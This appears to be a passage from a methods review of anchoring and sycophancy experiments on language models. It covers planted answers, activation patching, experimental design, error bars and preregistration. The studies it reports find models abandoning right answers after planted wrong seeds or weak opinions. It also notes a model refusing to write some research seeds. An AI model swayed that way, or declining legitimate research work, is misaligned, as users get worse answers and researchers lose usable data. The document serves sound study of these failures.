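The reasoning prompt halved Llama's anchoring on comparison questions and reduced Qwen's. But both models did worse with unrelated numbers, and Qwen's total over both kinds of question didn't improve (40.0% before, 40.8% after). The measure for unrelated numbers may partly explain the worse results, since it is sensitive to variation between runs and answers may vary more after reasoning.

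The gain on comparison questions may come from a warning about the anchor rather than from reasoning, because the prompt also instructed the model to consider how it would answer without a reference value. Huang and colleagues didn't test the warning and the reasoning separately.

They also found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor more often in its reasoning on questions where the anchor influenced its answer. They take this as a sign that other information dilutes the anchor's effect. But a model may mention a number because it is already relying on it, and when Kraishan forced models to mention the numbers, anchoring did not increase and may have decreased.

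### Whether the two studies conflict

Kraishan found no benefit from reasoning, while Huang and colleagues found the least anchoring in their two reasoning models. Those two models differ from the others in many ways besides reasoning, and the better of them was only about five percentage points ahead of GPT-4o. Kraishan's comparison is cleaner for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, because Kraishan tested each of them with reasoning on and off.

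The measures differ too. Huang and colleagues count the questions that pass a threshold, so a small reduction on many questions can change the count a lot. Kraishan averages the size of the shift. The most important difference is probably in the questions. A model can estimate the number of fjords in Norway from other things it knows, such as the length of the coast, but it can't work out a right answer for a business decision on an 11-point scale in this way.

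A test by Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, supports this explanation. They gave Tulu-3-8B, an open model, multiple-choice questions with a hint at a wrong option, and counted how often it gave up an answer it got right without the hint. When the model reasoned before answering, that rate fell from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions. Reasoning helps less on knowledge questions because a model can work out a sum without using the hint, but can't work out a fact it doesn't know.

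More recent models may show little of the effect for reasoning to reduce. In Jhang's experiment, random numbers hardly changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers at low or high reasoning effort. Numbers presented as coming from a reliable source changed its answers at low effort (an index of about 0.22) but not at high effort. If extra reasoning caused that difference, it made the model less responsive to a source presented as reliable in the prompt, which is an improvement only if the model already had a better estimate.

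### Answers that come before the reasoning

Extra reasoning can't achieve much if a model has already settled on its answer. Jo (2026) studied this possibility in *Committed Before Reasoning* with one trick question. The model must say whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

Jo put the question to Qwen3-8B 210 times, using five system prompts and switching the model's thinking mode on for half the runs. The model recommended walking 194 times, driving 10 times and neither 6 times, so 95% of its recommendations were wrong. Thinking mode helped only slightly, raising the number of correct recommendations to drive from 1 in 105 runs to 9 in 105.

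Thinking looked more useful in Jo's first attempt because a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply cut off 31 runs during the reasoning, before the model could give a wrong answer. The rate of wrong answers was between 45% and 95%, depending on the system prompt. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the rate was between 85% and 100%.

The 210 runs give a good estimate of how often this model fails on this question, but not on others. A wrong answer after long reasoning also doesn't prove that the model settled on the answer before reasoning, because it may have overlooked where the car was and reasoned to the wrong conclusion. The experiment didn't plant an answer, so its results apply to planted answers only by analogy.

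Jo looked for an earlier commitment with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal values. Shortly before the answer appeared, the oracle returned "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated text. It also returned "walk" in five of the six runs that ended in "drive", so an early leaning doesn't always decide the answer. The tool is also fragile. Even where the model had begun to write that it recommended walking, the oracle detected this in only 2 of 16 runs when Jo asked an open question, compared with 11 of 16 when Jo asked it to choose between "walk" and "drive".

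Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal values, give firmer evidence of early leanings. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), probes predicted the final answer before the reasoning began, with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks. Given one run of each outcome, a probe with that score would rank them correctly more than 90% of the time. Pushing the internal values in the direction found by the probe also changed the answer much more often than pushing them in an unrelated direction. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports similar results for decisions about whether to use a software tool, and the push changed the written reasoning as well as the decision.

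A model's answer can be predictable without being fixed. On an easy question, the model could lean towards the right answer from the start and then reach it by sound reasoning. The pushing experiments are better evidence that the early signal matters, but *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* acknowledges that the push may partly act on the choice of final answer without going through the reasoning.

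### Replacing a false statement partway through

A model can also state a wrong fact partway through an answer and then build on it. For example, it might give the wrong year for a prize and then name the wrong people as that year's other winners. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, collected 111 answers in which one of three models had built on a wrong fact. They cut each answer off at the wrong fact, inserted the right one and let the model continue. The share of answers with later errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

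Inserting a different wrong fact worked about as well as inserting the right one. Among the answers that the models continued in both cases, 45% had later errors after the right fact and 39% after the new wrong one, a difference that could be chance. When Sadi and colleagues asked the 111 questions again from scratch, the models answered only 2 correctly, so for nearly all of them, the models' first mistake was not keeping them from an answer they knew.

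How the answers were selected may explain much of the drop. Sadi and colleagues picked them because the model had built on its wrong fact, and nearly all of the original endings contained errors. Any change to the text leads to a new ending, and the new endings weren't selected for having errors. The study lacks a control that keeps the original wrong fact and samples several new endings from it.

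### Copying values from one run into another

The experiments so far relied on a model's answers or on signals read from its internal values. Patching methods change those values to show which ones carry a seed's influence. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. Within each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms the result.

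In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model answers *a* on its own but *b* when the user suggests *b*. The researcher runs the model with and without the suggestion and saves the activations. The researcher then reruns the prompt with the suggestion, but replaces the output of one attention head with its value from the run without the suggestion. If the answer returns to *a*, that head helped carry the suggestion's influence.

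Huang and colleagues used a variant of this method on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They ran a prompt with an anchor, ran it again with random noise added to the key words, and then restored the original activation of one word in one layer. They measured how far this brought the output back:

$$\Delta D = D_{KL}(P_{\text{original}} \,\|\, P_{\text{noisy}}) - D_{KL}(P_{\text{original}} \,\|\, P_{\text{restored}})$$

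Each $P$ is the model's probability distribution for the next token, and $D_{KL}$ measures how much two distributions differ. A large $\Delta D$ means the restored activation has a large effect on the model's prediction.

The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered in the early layers and hardly at all after the middle layers. The model's own reply to the comparison question had almost no effect. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and that reasoning may therefore be able to weaken it.

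That conclusion is based on ten questions and one model, and the pattern isn't specific to anchoring. Almost any important word would matter most in the early layers, because once attention heads have passed its information on to later tokens, restoring the word itself no longer helps. The measure also counts any change in the output, not only changes towards the anchor.

### Estimating the effect of every connection

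Patching components one at a time is slow, and a model has far more connections between components than components. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{anchor}} - a_{\text{control}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is an activation, $m$ is the output that the researcher wants to explain, and the last term, the gradient, is how much $m$ changes per unit of $a$ when $a$ changes slightly. If the anchor raises an activation by 2, and each unit of increase lowers $m$ by 0.3, the estimated effect is −0.6. The estimate can be wrong when the change is large, so researchers check it by patching the connections with the largest estimated effects.

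*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* applies this method to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The output $m$ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the anchor. The control prompts replace the slot machine's number with a string of Xs of the same token length. High anchors lowered $m$ by an average of 7.1 in the instruction-tuned Qwen model and 1.4 in the instruction-tuned Llama model.

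To check the rankings, the study kept the top-ranked parts of the model at their control values and gave everything else its value from the anchored run. If those parts carry the anchor's influence, $m$ should return to its control level. Averaged over selections of different sizes, the best method for ranking connections recovered 92% to 97% of the difference in $m$ between the anchored and control runs, while rankings of whole components recovered 36% to 71%. Part of this advantage is expected, because connections allow a finer selection than whole components do.

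Low and high anchors appear to work through many of the same connections. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both, and a ranking of connections made with low anchors worked nearly as well for high ones. In Llama, the important connections were mostly in the earlier layers, consistent with Huang and colleagues' result for the same model. In Qwen, they were in the middle and later layers, so early processing is not a general feature of anchoring.

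Training also changed which connections carried the anchor's effect. For low anchors, the top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the difference in the base Qwen model, but the same number recovered only 29% when the ranking came from the instruction-tuned version. A developer who blocks a pathway in one version of a model would have to check whether the block still works after further training.

### How much the anchor contributes to the output

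*Anchors in the Machine* uses only the prompt and the output probabilities, in six models with between about 0.1 and 7 billion parameters. It divides the prompt into a scene, such as a roulette wheel, a comparison question, a request for an estimate, and the anchor. The anchor's contribution to a possible answer $y$ is its Banzhaf value, a measure that comes from the analysis of voting power:

$$\beta(y) = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{S} \left[ \log P(y \mid S \text{ with anchor}) - \log P(y \mid S) \right]$$

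The sum runs over the eight possible combinations $S$ of the other three parts, so the value is the average change in the log-probability of $y$ when the anchor is added.

Higher anchors usually raised the estimates, but the anchor's contribution didn't always rise with them. In GPT-Neo-125M, for example, estimates mostly went up while the contribution went down. The anchor could still have moved the estimates, because the study averages its contribution over all 101 answers from 0% to 100%. This average reflects whether the anchor makes percentages in general more likely, not where it pulls the estimate. If an anchor of 65 makes answers near 65 more likely and the others less likely, the changes can cancel out in the average even though the estimate has moved.

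### The same attention heads for different seeds

Gupta and colleagues tested whether different kinds of hint work through the same attention heads. The hints were a user's suggestion, an invented earlier answer presented as the model's own, an irrelevant fact about one of the wrong options, and an example that gave the same question with a wrong answer. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, patching eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the hints had changed. Patching eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

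A planted answer and a user's opinion seem to work largely through the same heads. This fits Ni's finding that a worked solution protects right answers equally well no matter who is credited with it. Ownership could still have an effect, because a label saying whose answer it is could change how strongly those heads respond. The heads may also be specific to multiple choice, where every hint points to a lettered option. When models wrote free answers, patching these heads reversed only 16% of the changes in Gemma 2 2B and 7% in Llama 3.1 8B, and the Llama figure was barely above the result for random heads.

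The heads were already present before the models became assistants. Fine-tuning the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations, none of which contained hints, was enough to make it follow hints in a chat. In the two training pipelines that Gupta and colleagues followed, the final reinforcement learning stage strengthened the effect in 12 of 13 comparisons. A model can therefore become easier to sway even if no training example rewards agreement.

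Gupta and colleagues also tried to make models resist hints by shifting their internal values towards higher confidence, but this had no consistent effect across 13 settings. Owusu and Feldman had found that confident answers move less after an anchor, yet artificially raising confidence apparently doesn't protect them in the same way.

### What a pathway can't settle

Patching requires access to a model's internal values, which the companies behind the leading models don't make public. The studies here trace pathways in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Their results may not carry over to much larger models, because the effect was spread over more heads in Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model in which Gupta and colleagues traced the heads, than in smaller ones.

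Finding the pathway also doesn't show whether the model was right to use the seed. Even a model that weighed a good adviser's answer exactly as Bayes' rule requires would need some mechanism to carry that answer to its output, and patching that mechanism would change the result.

A second experiment by Sadi and colleagues has this problem. It compared Pythia models, which use attention, with Mamba models, which were trained on the same data but use a different mechanism. When a text of 31 lines contained a false statement, Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters repeated it at least 94% of the time, while Mamba models of similar size repeated it 29% to 76% of the time. The type of model clearly matters, but the prompt's worked examples included instructions to answer only from the text, which the Pythia models were arguably following.

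Reducing a model's attention to a hint removes the hint's benefits as well as its harms. When Gupta and colleagues cut Gemma 2 2B's attention to a hint to about a tenth of its normal level, they removed 75% of the errors that wrong hints had added and 76% of the accuracy that right hints had added. The same model picked the suggested option on 71% of questions when the user claimed to know nothing about the topic and to be almost certainly wrong, compared with 14% without a hint. Following such a hint so often is hard to justify, but the hint's wording and the model's answers are enough to show that, without locating the attention heads involved.

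## How to design and replicate a seeded experiment

A seeded experiment needs only prompts and answers, so anyone with access to a model can run one. The hard part is ruling out other reasons for a changed answer. This procedure suits multiple-choice questions with an answer key:

1. State the effect to be estimated as a difference between two rates, such as the error rate after a planted wrong answer minus the error rate without it.
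2. Ask every question repeatedly without a seed, and separate stable questions from boundary items.
3. Check the answer key and mark the questions where it looks wrong.
4. Prepare a right seed, a wrong seed and a content-free seed for each question.
5. Fix the wording of the prompt, the position of the seed and the source it names.
6. Shuffle the answer options, using the same orders in every condition.
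7. Run a matched control for every condition.
8. Score the final answers by a rule written in advance, which also covers refusals and unfinished replies.
9. Calculate the effect for each question separately, then average over questions.

### Choosing the questions

Researchers should state which questions the measured effect applies to. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions that the set represents. A researcher interested only in 100 particular questions just has to collect enough answers to each, but one making a claim about exam questions in general also has to account for chance in which 100 were chosen.

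Screening takes more repeats than one might expect. If a model gives the same answer in seven independent draws, the chance that it gives another answer next time could still be as high as 35%, at 95% confidence. With 21 draws, the limit is 13%. *Position Matters More Than Channel* used seven screening prompts per question, but for 23% of the questions two of the randomly drawn option orders were the same, so fewer than seven prompts were distinct.

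Separating stable questions from near-boundary ones matters because the effects differ so much. Huang and Zhang found that a user's opposing opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 92 points on its ten near-boundary moral questions, but by an average of 25.5 points over all questions. The stable questions should still be kept, because there were so many of them that they produced about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most. Each model also needs its own screening, because the near-boundary questions often differed between models.

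The screening answers shouldn't also serve as the baseline. Some questions look like boundary items only because a few draws happened to disagree, and their answers will be more uniform when the model is sampled again. A researcher who compares seeded answers with the screening answers would mistake that change for an effect of the seed.

Wrong answer keys are a bigger problem among boundary items. Claude Sonnet 5.5 disputed 11.2% of the keys it checked for Ni. It accepted the key for 94% of the known questions used in the experiments but only 79% of the boundary items. This makes sense because a good model will rarely match a wrong key seven times in a row but may match it occasionally. If the key is wrong, a model that sensibly adopts a planted answer will count as anchored. The auditing model can also make mistakes, so it is best to analyse the data both with and without the disputed questions,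 as Ni did.

### Writing the seeds

A seeded experiment needs correct seeds as well as wrong ones, because if every seed were wrong, a model that ignores everything it reads would get the best score.

The choice of wrong answer affects the result. For each question, Ni used the wrong option that the model had favored most during screening, which probably produces a larger effect than a random wrong option would. Either choice is defensible, but results from the two aren't comparable.

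Seeds written by a model have to be checked. Of the 1,186 wrong solutions that Gemma 3 27B wrote for Ni, 59 didn't end on the intended answer. Huang and Zhang accepted a planted explanation only if its length was within 30% of the target and its last line gave the planted verdict. Claude Opus 5 refused to write some of these explanations, almost always when the verdict was one it had never given in screening. Seeds missing because of refusals like these aren't a random sample, so leaving them out changes which questions the result applies to.

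A content-free seed is meant to isolate the effect of extra text, but filler can have its own effects. Sentences such as "I want to be careful here", placed before a false argument, raised the error rate of Ni's model on known questions by 3.9 points. Everyday sentences added to a bare wrong note had lowered it. Filler is also hard to match in length. The first filler had as many characters as the answer it replaced but about a third more words. One of Huang and Zhang's fillers was 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's explanations, and they could not separate the effect of its length from that of its content. Any experiment with a filler control should therefore also include a control with no seed.

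Small changes in wording can matter as much as the seed. When Huang and Zhang replaced an early version of the line "I don't think your answer is right", Claude Sonnet 5's result on the same questions changed by 20 points. They also found that a mistake in building the prompts had turned a line meant to oppose the planted answer into one that supported it, so they reported those results under the wording actually sent. Saving every complete prompt and reading a few before the main run is an easy way to catch such errors.

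Shuffling the options stops a preference for one letter from looking like a preference for the seed. A planted argument should refer to an option's content, not its letter, so that the same text works in every order. Yes/no questions need a similar precaution. Huang and Zhang asked both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable, because "no" means opposite things in the two versions. Pushback shifted answers towards "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and line, and towards "yes" in only 9. With only one version, part of that shift would have looked like a change of verdict.

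### Controls and scoring

Every condition needs its own control because a seed can change the answers before anything challenges them. On boundary items that Ni's model had first answered correctly, a bare wrong note raised the error rate from 18.0% to 37.6% when it followed a planted wrong solution, and from 5.2% to 27.6% when there was no planted solution. The note therefore added about 20 points after the wrong solution and 22 points without it, so there is no sign that the solution made the note more persuasive. Without the controls, the 10-point difference between 37.6% and 27.6% could be mistaken for such an effect.

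The scoring rule must define what counts as a final answer. Ni accepted an answer line only if nothing of substance followed it, and counted a reply as unfinished if the argument continued after that line. A looser rule would have added only 58 answers among 169,666 outputs, so the choice made almost no difference, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

Unfinished replies are a bigger problem, because models often fail to finish under the same conditions that make them go back and forth between answers. When the output limit cut off 510 of Claude Opus 5's replies to planted answers, Huang and Zhang sent those prompts again with twice the limit. They recovered 509 replies, and in 319 of them the model dropped the planted answer. Leaving out the cut-off replies would have made the model look more likely to keep planted answers than it was.

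If a rerun isn't possible, worst-case bounds show how much the missing replies could change the result. Suppose the control has 100 finished replies with 10 errors, and the seeded condition has 80 finished replies with 24 errors, plus 20 unfinished replies. Among finished replies, the error rates are 10% and 30%, a difference of 20 points. If all the unfinished replies would have been right, the seeded error rate is 24% and the difference is 14 points. If they would all have been wrong, the rate is 44% and the difference is 34 points. The seed raised errors in either case, at least in this sample.

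The bounds aren't always so conclusive. When Ni credited a bare answer to another participant, the output limit cut off about a fifth of the replies. The answer appeared to reduce the effect of a wrong note by 9.4 points, but the bounds ran from a reduction of 42.5 points to an increase of 11.8.

### Runs that differ without a seed

Identical prompts can give different answers even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding). Rounding errors vary with the hardware and with the other requests a server is processing. When two tokens are almost equally likely, these errors can change which one is picked, and the texts diverge from there.

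*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt under five server loads, one of which changed Qwen3-8B's output from the 58th token on. To see how often this matters, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran four models on 6,596 versions of school maths questions. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of outcomes changed, about equally in both directions. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), changing the type or number of processors can also change greedy outputs, but using 32-bit precision almost eliminates the variation.

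The changes are more common on boundary items. Ni ran the plain prompt twice with greedy decoding, and 5.2% of the right answers to boundary items were wrong the second time, even without a planted answer. If the first run had served as the control, those errors would have counted as effects of the seed. Mixing runs is risky for the same reason. When Ni regenerated only the replies that had hit the output limit, most of the new texts didn't continue the old ones, so the published analysis uses a complete run at the higher limit.

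Greedy decoding also hides any shift that doesn't change the most likely answer, and it can exaggerate those that do. If there are two options and a seed raises the probability of the wrong one from 45% to 55%, the answer changes every time. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, and recommends using the option probabilities or averaging several sampled answers instead.

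### Why 5,000 answers are not 5,000 observations

Suppose a researcher asks 100 questions 50 times each. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, the 5,000 answers contain no more information than 100. If the answers vary, the repeats give a better estimate for those 100 questions, but no information about questions the researcher didn't ask.

Miller gives a formula for the standard error, the typical size of the random error in an average score:

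$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{questions}} + \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{K}\right)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions and $K$ is the number of answers to each. $V_{\text{questions}}$ is the variance between questions in the chance of a right answer, and $V_{\text{answers}}$ is the variance of repeated answers to the same question, averaged over questions. If the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two variances are 1/12 and 1/6. The table applies the formula to several designs.

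| Design | Answers | Standard error, points | Equivalent number of independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, once each | 100 | 5.0 | 100 |
| 100 questions, 50 times each | 5,000 | 2.9 | 288 |
| 500 questions, 10 times each | 5,000 | 1.4 | 1,250 |
| 5,000 questions, once each | 5,000 | 0.7 | 5,000 |

Treating the 100 × 50 design as 5,000 independent answers would give a standard error of 0.7 points, about a quarter of the true figure. Repeating the same 100 questions, however many times, would never give more information than 300 independent answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns psychologists about a version of this mistake, counting 1,000 replies from one model as 1,000 participants.

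The calculation for a seed uses differences. For each question $i$, the researcher subtracts the control rate from the seeded rate to get $d_i$. The estimated effect is the average of these differences, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}(\bar d) = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_d$ is their standard deviation. Pairing the conditions in this way removes the variation that comes from some questions simply being harder than others. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates the gain with a test of 164 programming problems. Two models with scores near 50% would have to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to detect it, by 8 points with pairing, and by 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over repeated answers.

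Repeats therefore help more in a paired comparison than in the table above. Wang found that when questions are paired, the noise from sampling answers usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. This should often hold for seeded experiments, which compare a model with itself.

By the same formula, a researcher needs about $7.8\,s_d^2/\delta^2$ questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of $\delta$. If the standard deviation of the effect across questions is 30 points, detecting an average effect of 5 points takes about 280 questions, and detecting one of 10 points takes about 70.

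A bootstrap is another way to get an interval. The computer draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the answers to each question together. It recalculates the effect, repeats the whole process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Resampling single answers would bring back the error of treating the 5,000 answers as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that paraphrases of a question also belong together.

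Questions can also be related to one another. Huang and Zhang compared how often Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped its less usual and its more usual answers to arithmetic problems when nobody objected. The difference was 27 points (interval 18 to 37). But the problems came from only five depths (numbers of rounds in the calculation), and treating the depths as the independent units gave an interval from 1 to 62. The wider interval is safer for estimating the difference at other depths, because the narrower one applies to those five.

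Running many tests raises the chance of a false positive. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first failure. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either method to every comparison, not just the ones a user wants to report. Huang and Zhang used Holm's method for nine main tests that they had picked after a first look at the data, and they acknowledge that the correction doesn't cover that selection.

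### Three kinds of replication

Running the same prompts again checks whether the result was luck and whether the model has changed since. Huang and Zhang sent identical prompts again a month later and found differences in 2 of 41 comparisons, about what chance would produce. In an earlier rerun, one of Gemini 3.5 Flash's results fell by 29 points, and they collected that model's data again. Even if a rerun gives the same result, the effect could still depend on an odd phrase in the prompt, because the rerun uses the same phrase.

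Independently written prompts can help show whether a result depends on the original wording. For Ni's second version of the placement experiment, a writer who hadn't seen the original prompt wrote a new one. Before looking at the results, Ni froze the new prompt and recorded its hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change. The second version also used different processors and a longer output limit, so the new wording may not be the only reason bare notes had a weaker effect.

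In their replication, Huang and Zhang used 80 new moral questions and paraphrased every line of pushback. Their main claim was that the models that give way to opinions aren't the same ones that give way to challenges. In the original experiment, the correlation between model rankings was 0.86 higher within each type of pushback than between the types. In the replication, it was 0.65 higher. The paraphrase of "Are you sure?" reproduced the original ranking least well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with at least 0.74 for the other lines. Changing both the questions and the wording makes a successful replication more convincing, though it would have made a failure harder to explain.

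Testing new models and tasks shows how widely a result applies. An opposing opinion moved GPT-5-mini 61 points more on near-boundary moral questions than on near-boundary arithmetic. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 13 points on the moral questions overall but by about 70 on arithmetic. Neither model's result on one task would have predicted its result on the other. A failure to replicate on a new model or task shows that the finding doesn't apply everywhere, not that the original finding was wrong.

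### One anchoring test in 2,430 versions

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much freedom a researcher has before anyone attempts a replication. The experiment measured the anchoring index under every combination of six choices:

- nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families
- three system prompts (a humanlike persona, an incentive or nothing)
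- three distances between the anchor and the true value
- three ways of presenting the anchor (in a comparison question, embedded in the text or mentioned incidentally)
- five estimation questions
- two rules for outliers, which either keep or exclude them

The 2,430 results ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could choose among them to report that language models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor, or that they move away from the anchor. A selective report could even include several models and look like a robustness check.

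Vaccaro reports the range but not how much each choice contributed to it. Some of the spread is expected, because a sensible model should respond more to an anchor in a comparison question than to an incidental number. Each result also covers only one of the five questions, and an average over all five would vary less. The outlier rule changes only the analysis, so the 2,430 results come from at most 1,215 separate sets of answers. The extremes therefore overstate how far two careful studies would disagree, but they show what someone could find by searching through these choices.

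### Preregistration and its limits

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting the data, so that readers can distinguish a planned test from a pattern noticed afterwards. Researchers using Vaccaro's template for experiments on models specify the exact model version, settings, full prompts, main outcome, statistical test and treatment of refusals. They also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. The plan may include rules for adjusting the experiment, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%.

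Horton and colleagues have objected that preregistration offers little when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to search for a version that works. That seems right, but someone can also run the whole search first and then register the version that worked, so the template relies on researchers being honest about their pilots.

A model can become unavailable before a registered study is finished. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested 12 models as graders of student essays in Portuguese and English, but the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 between the two rounds of data collection. The registered plan didn't allow a substitute, so Sunkavalli kept the model's Portuguese scores, reported that it had no English ones and listed the change with the other deviations from the plan.

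To detect changes in the models, the study used what it calls canaries: every model graded the same 12 essays at temperature 0 at the start, partway through and at the end. A silent update can do more damage than a withdrawal and is harder to notice, because a withdrawn model stops replying. When Sunkavalli compared five older models with their successors, average scores moved by 19 to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, some up and some down. Regrading 20 fixed essays would usually have been enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest took about 100. In a seeded experiment, a fixed set of seeded and unseeded prompts could be used to detect model changes in the same way.

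A plan can also be too vague. Sunkavalli predicted that the models would match the accuracy of trained human graders, but didn't say on how many of the four English essay sets. The best model did so on one, and Sunkavalli counted the prediction as failed. The date of the plan is also uncertain, because the public copy went up after data collection and the only earlier record was in files that Sunkavalli controlled. Registering the plan on an independent site before collecting data would have avoided this uncertainty.

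With an open model, a researcher can save the exact weights and software, so a provider can't withdraw or update the model during the study. With a closed model, the researcher should state in the plan what happens if access ends, and run seeded and control prompts side by side so that an update affects both. The researcher can also finish the prompts on current models, register them, and run the main test on the first suitable model released afterwards, so that nobody could have tuned the prompts to that model.

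## How to tell anchoring from reasoning in the results

Even in a well-run experiment, a model may move towards the planted answer because it copies it or because it uses it sensibly, and it may do both on different questions. It may also ignore the planted answer and solve the question again. Researchers can rarely tell these apart from accuracy alone, so they also have to look at which answers changed and what happens when the planted answer or its source is different.

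### A worked example

In this invented example, a researcher asks a model the same 100 questions three times: with no planted answer, with a wrong answer planted, and with the right answer planted. For simplicity, assume that the model always gives the same answer to the same question when no answer is planted.

| Final answer | No seed | Wrong seed | Right seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 55 | 88 |
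| The wrong answer used as a seed | 12 | 38 | 5 |
| Another wrong answer | 18 | 7 | 7 |

The model answers 70% of the questions correctly on its own but only 55% when it is first given a wrong answer, so the planted errors lower its accuracy by 15 percentage points. A developer could truthfully report that the model corrected 55% of the planted errors, but that figure alone would not show the drop.

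After wrong seeds, 38 final answers match the seed. The model would have given 12 of those answers without the seed, so the excess adoption is 26 points. In these 26 cases, the seed replaced a right answer 15 times and a different wrong answer 11 times. The fall in accuracy reflects only the 15.

Excess adoption also distinguishes a pull towards the seed from general confusion. If a wrong seed only confused a model on four-option questions, about a third of the right answers it abandoned would change to the planted option. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that when 23 models saw four simulated peers agree on a wrong answer, 83.6% of the right answers they abandoned on MMLU changed to the peers' answer. Chance matches are even rarer on open-ended questions, which is why *CRoS* (2026), a study of training models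 to write more faithful reasoning, uses such questions to test its wrong hints.

### Fitting a copying model

The simplest explanation of the table is that the model takes the seed with probability $s$ and otherwise re-solves the question. If its accuracy alone is $A_0$, its accuracy with seeds should be

$$A_{\text{wrong}} = (1-s)A_0 \qquad\qquad A_{\text{right}} = s + (1-s)A_0$$

The wrong seeds give $s = 1 - 55/70 = 0.21$, and the right seeds give $s = (88-70)/(100-70) = 0.60$. No single copying rate fits both results, because a rate of 0.21 would produce only 76 right answers after right seeds, and a rate of 0.60 would leave only 28 after wrong seeds. Even with 100 questions, chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

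A right seed can raise the score only on the 30 questions the model would otherwise miss, which are probably the ones where it is least sure, while wrong seeds lower the score mostly on the 70 it can answer. The table therefore doesn't show that the model checks the seeds and accepts the good ones.

A fairer comparison uses the 18 questions on which the model, without a seed, gives a wrong answer different from the wrong seed. When shown the wrong seed, it switched to it on 11 of these 18 questions, or 61%. When shown a right seed, it switched to it on 18 of the 30 questions it would otherwise have missed, or 60%. A model that never checked a seed, but copied 60% of seeds on questions it would otherwise miss and 21% on questions it would otherwise get right, would produce every number in the table, to within rounding.

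Models tend to switch answers more often when they are unsure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models the same questions 50 or 100 times each to see where their answers varied, and then had a user suggest a new wrong option. Averaged over the models, the switch rate was 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points higher on questions with varying answers, depending on the subject. Llama 3.3 70B's switch rate on economics was 7% where its answers never varied and 77% where they did. But uncertainty made little difference for GPT-5.4 on medical diagnosis, where it switched on 17% of the questions it had answered consistently and 18% of those it hadn't.

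### A constant push

A copying rate that depends on confidence may have a simpler form underneath. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, added a line such as "My dog thinks the answer is (B)" to multiple-choice questions and gave them to three small reasoning models up to 500 times each. In other versions, the opinion came from a friend or a professor. They found that a hint adds a roughly constant amount, on average, to the log-odds of the option it names:

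$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \Delta$$

Here $p$ is the option's probability without the hint, $p'$ is its probability with the hint, and $\Delta$ is the push. The average push hardly depended on $p$ between 10% and 90%, although individual questions varied a lot. The probabilities of the other options stayed in roughly the same proportions to one another.

A push of 2 raises an option from 3% to 19%, or from 30% to 76%. Under the copying model, these are copying rates of 0.16 and 0.66, so the same push looks like weak copying on one question and strong copying on another. It can also make right seeds look more persuasive than wrong ones, since the right option usually starts with a higher probability.

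A model that correctly applied Bayes' rule to a source of fixed accuracy would also show a constant push, so we have to tell anchoring from justified use by the size of the push rather than its constancy. On a four-option question, a push of 2 is correct for a source that is right 71% of the time. The dog's opinion produced an average push of at least 2 in both Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, so both models in effect treated the dog as right on about seven questions in ten.

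### Comparing seeds at equal confidence

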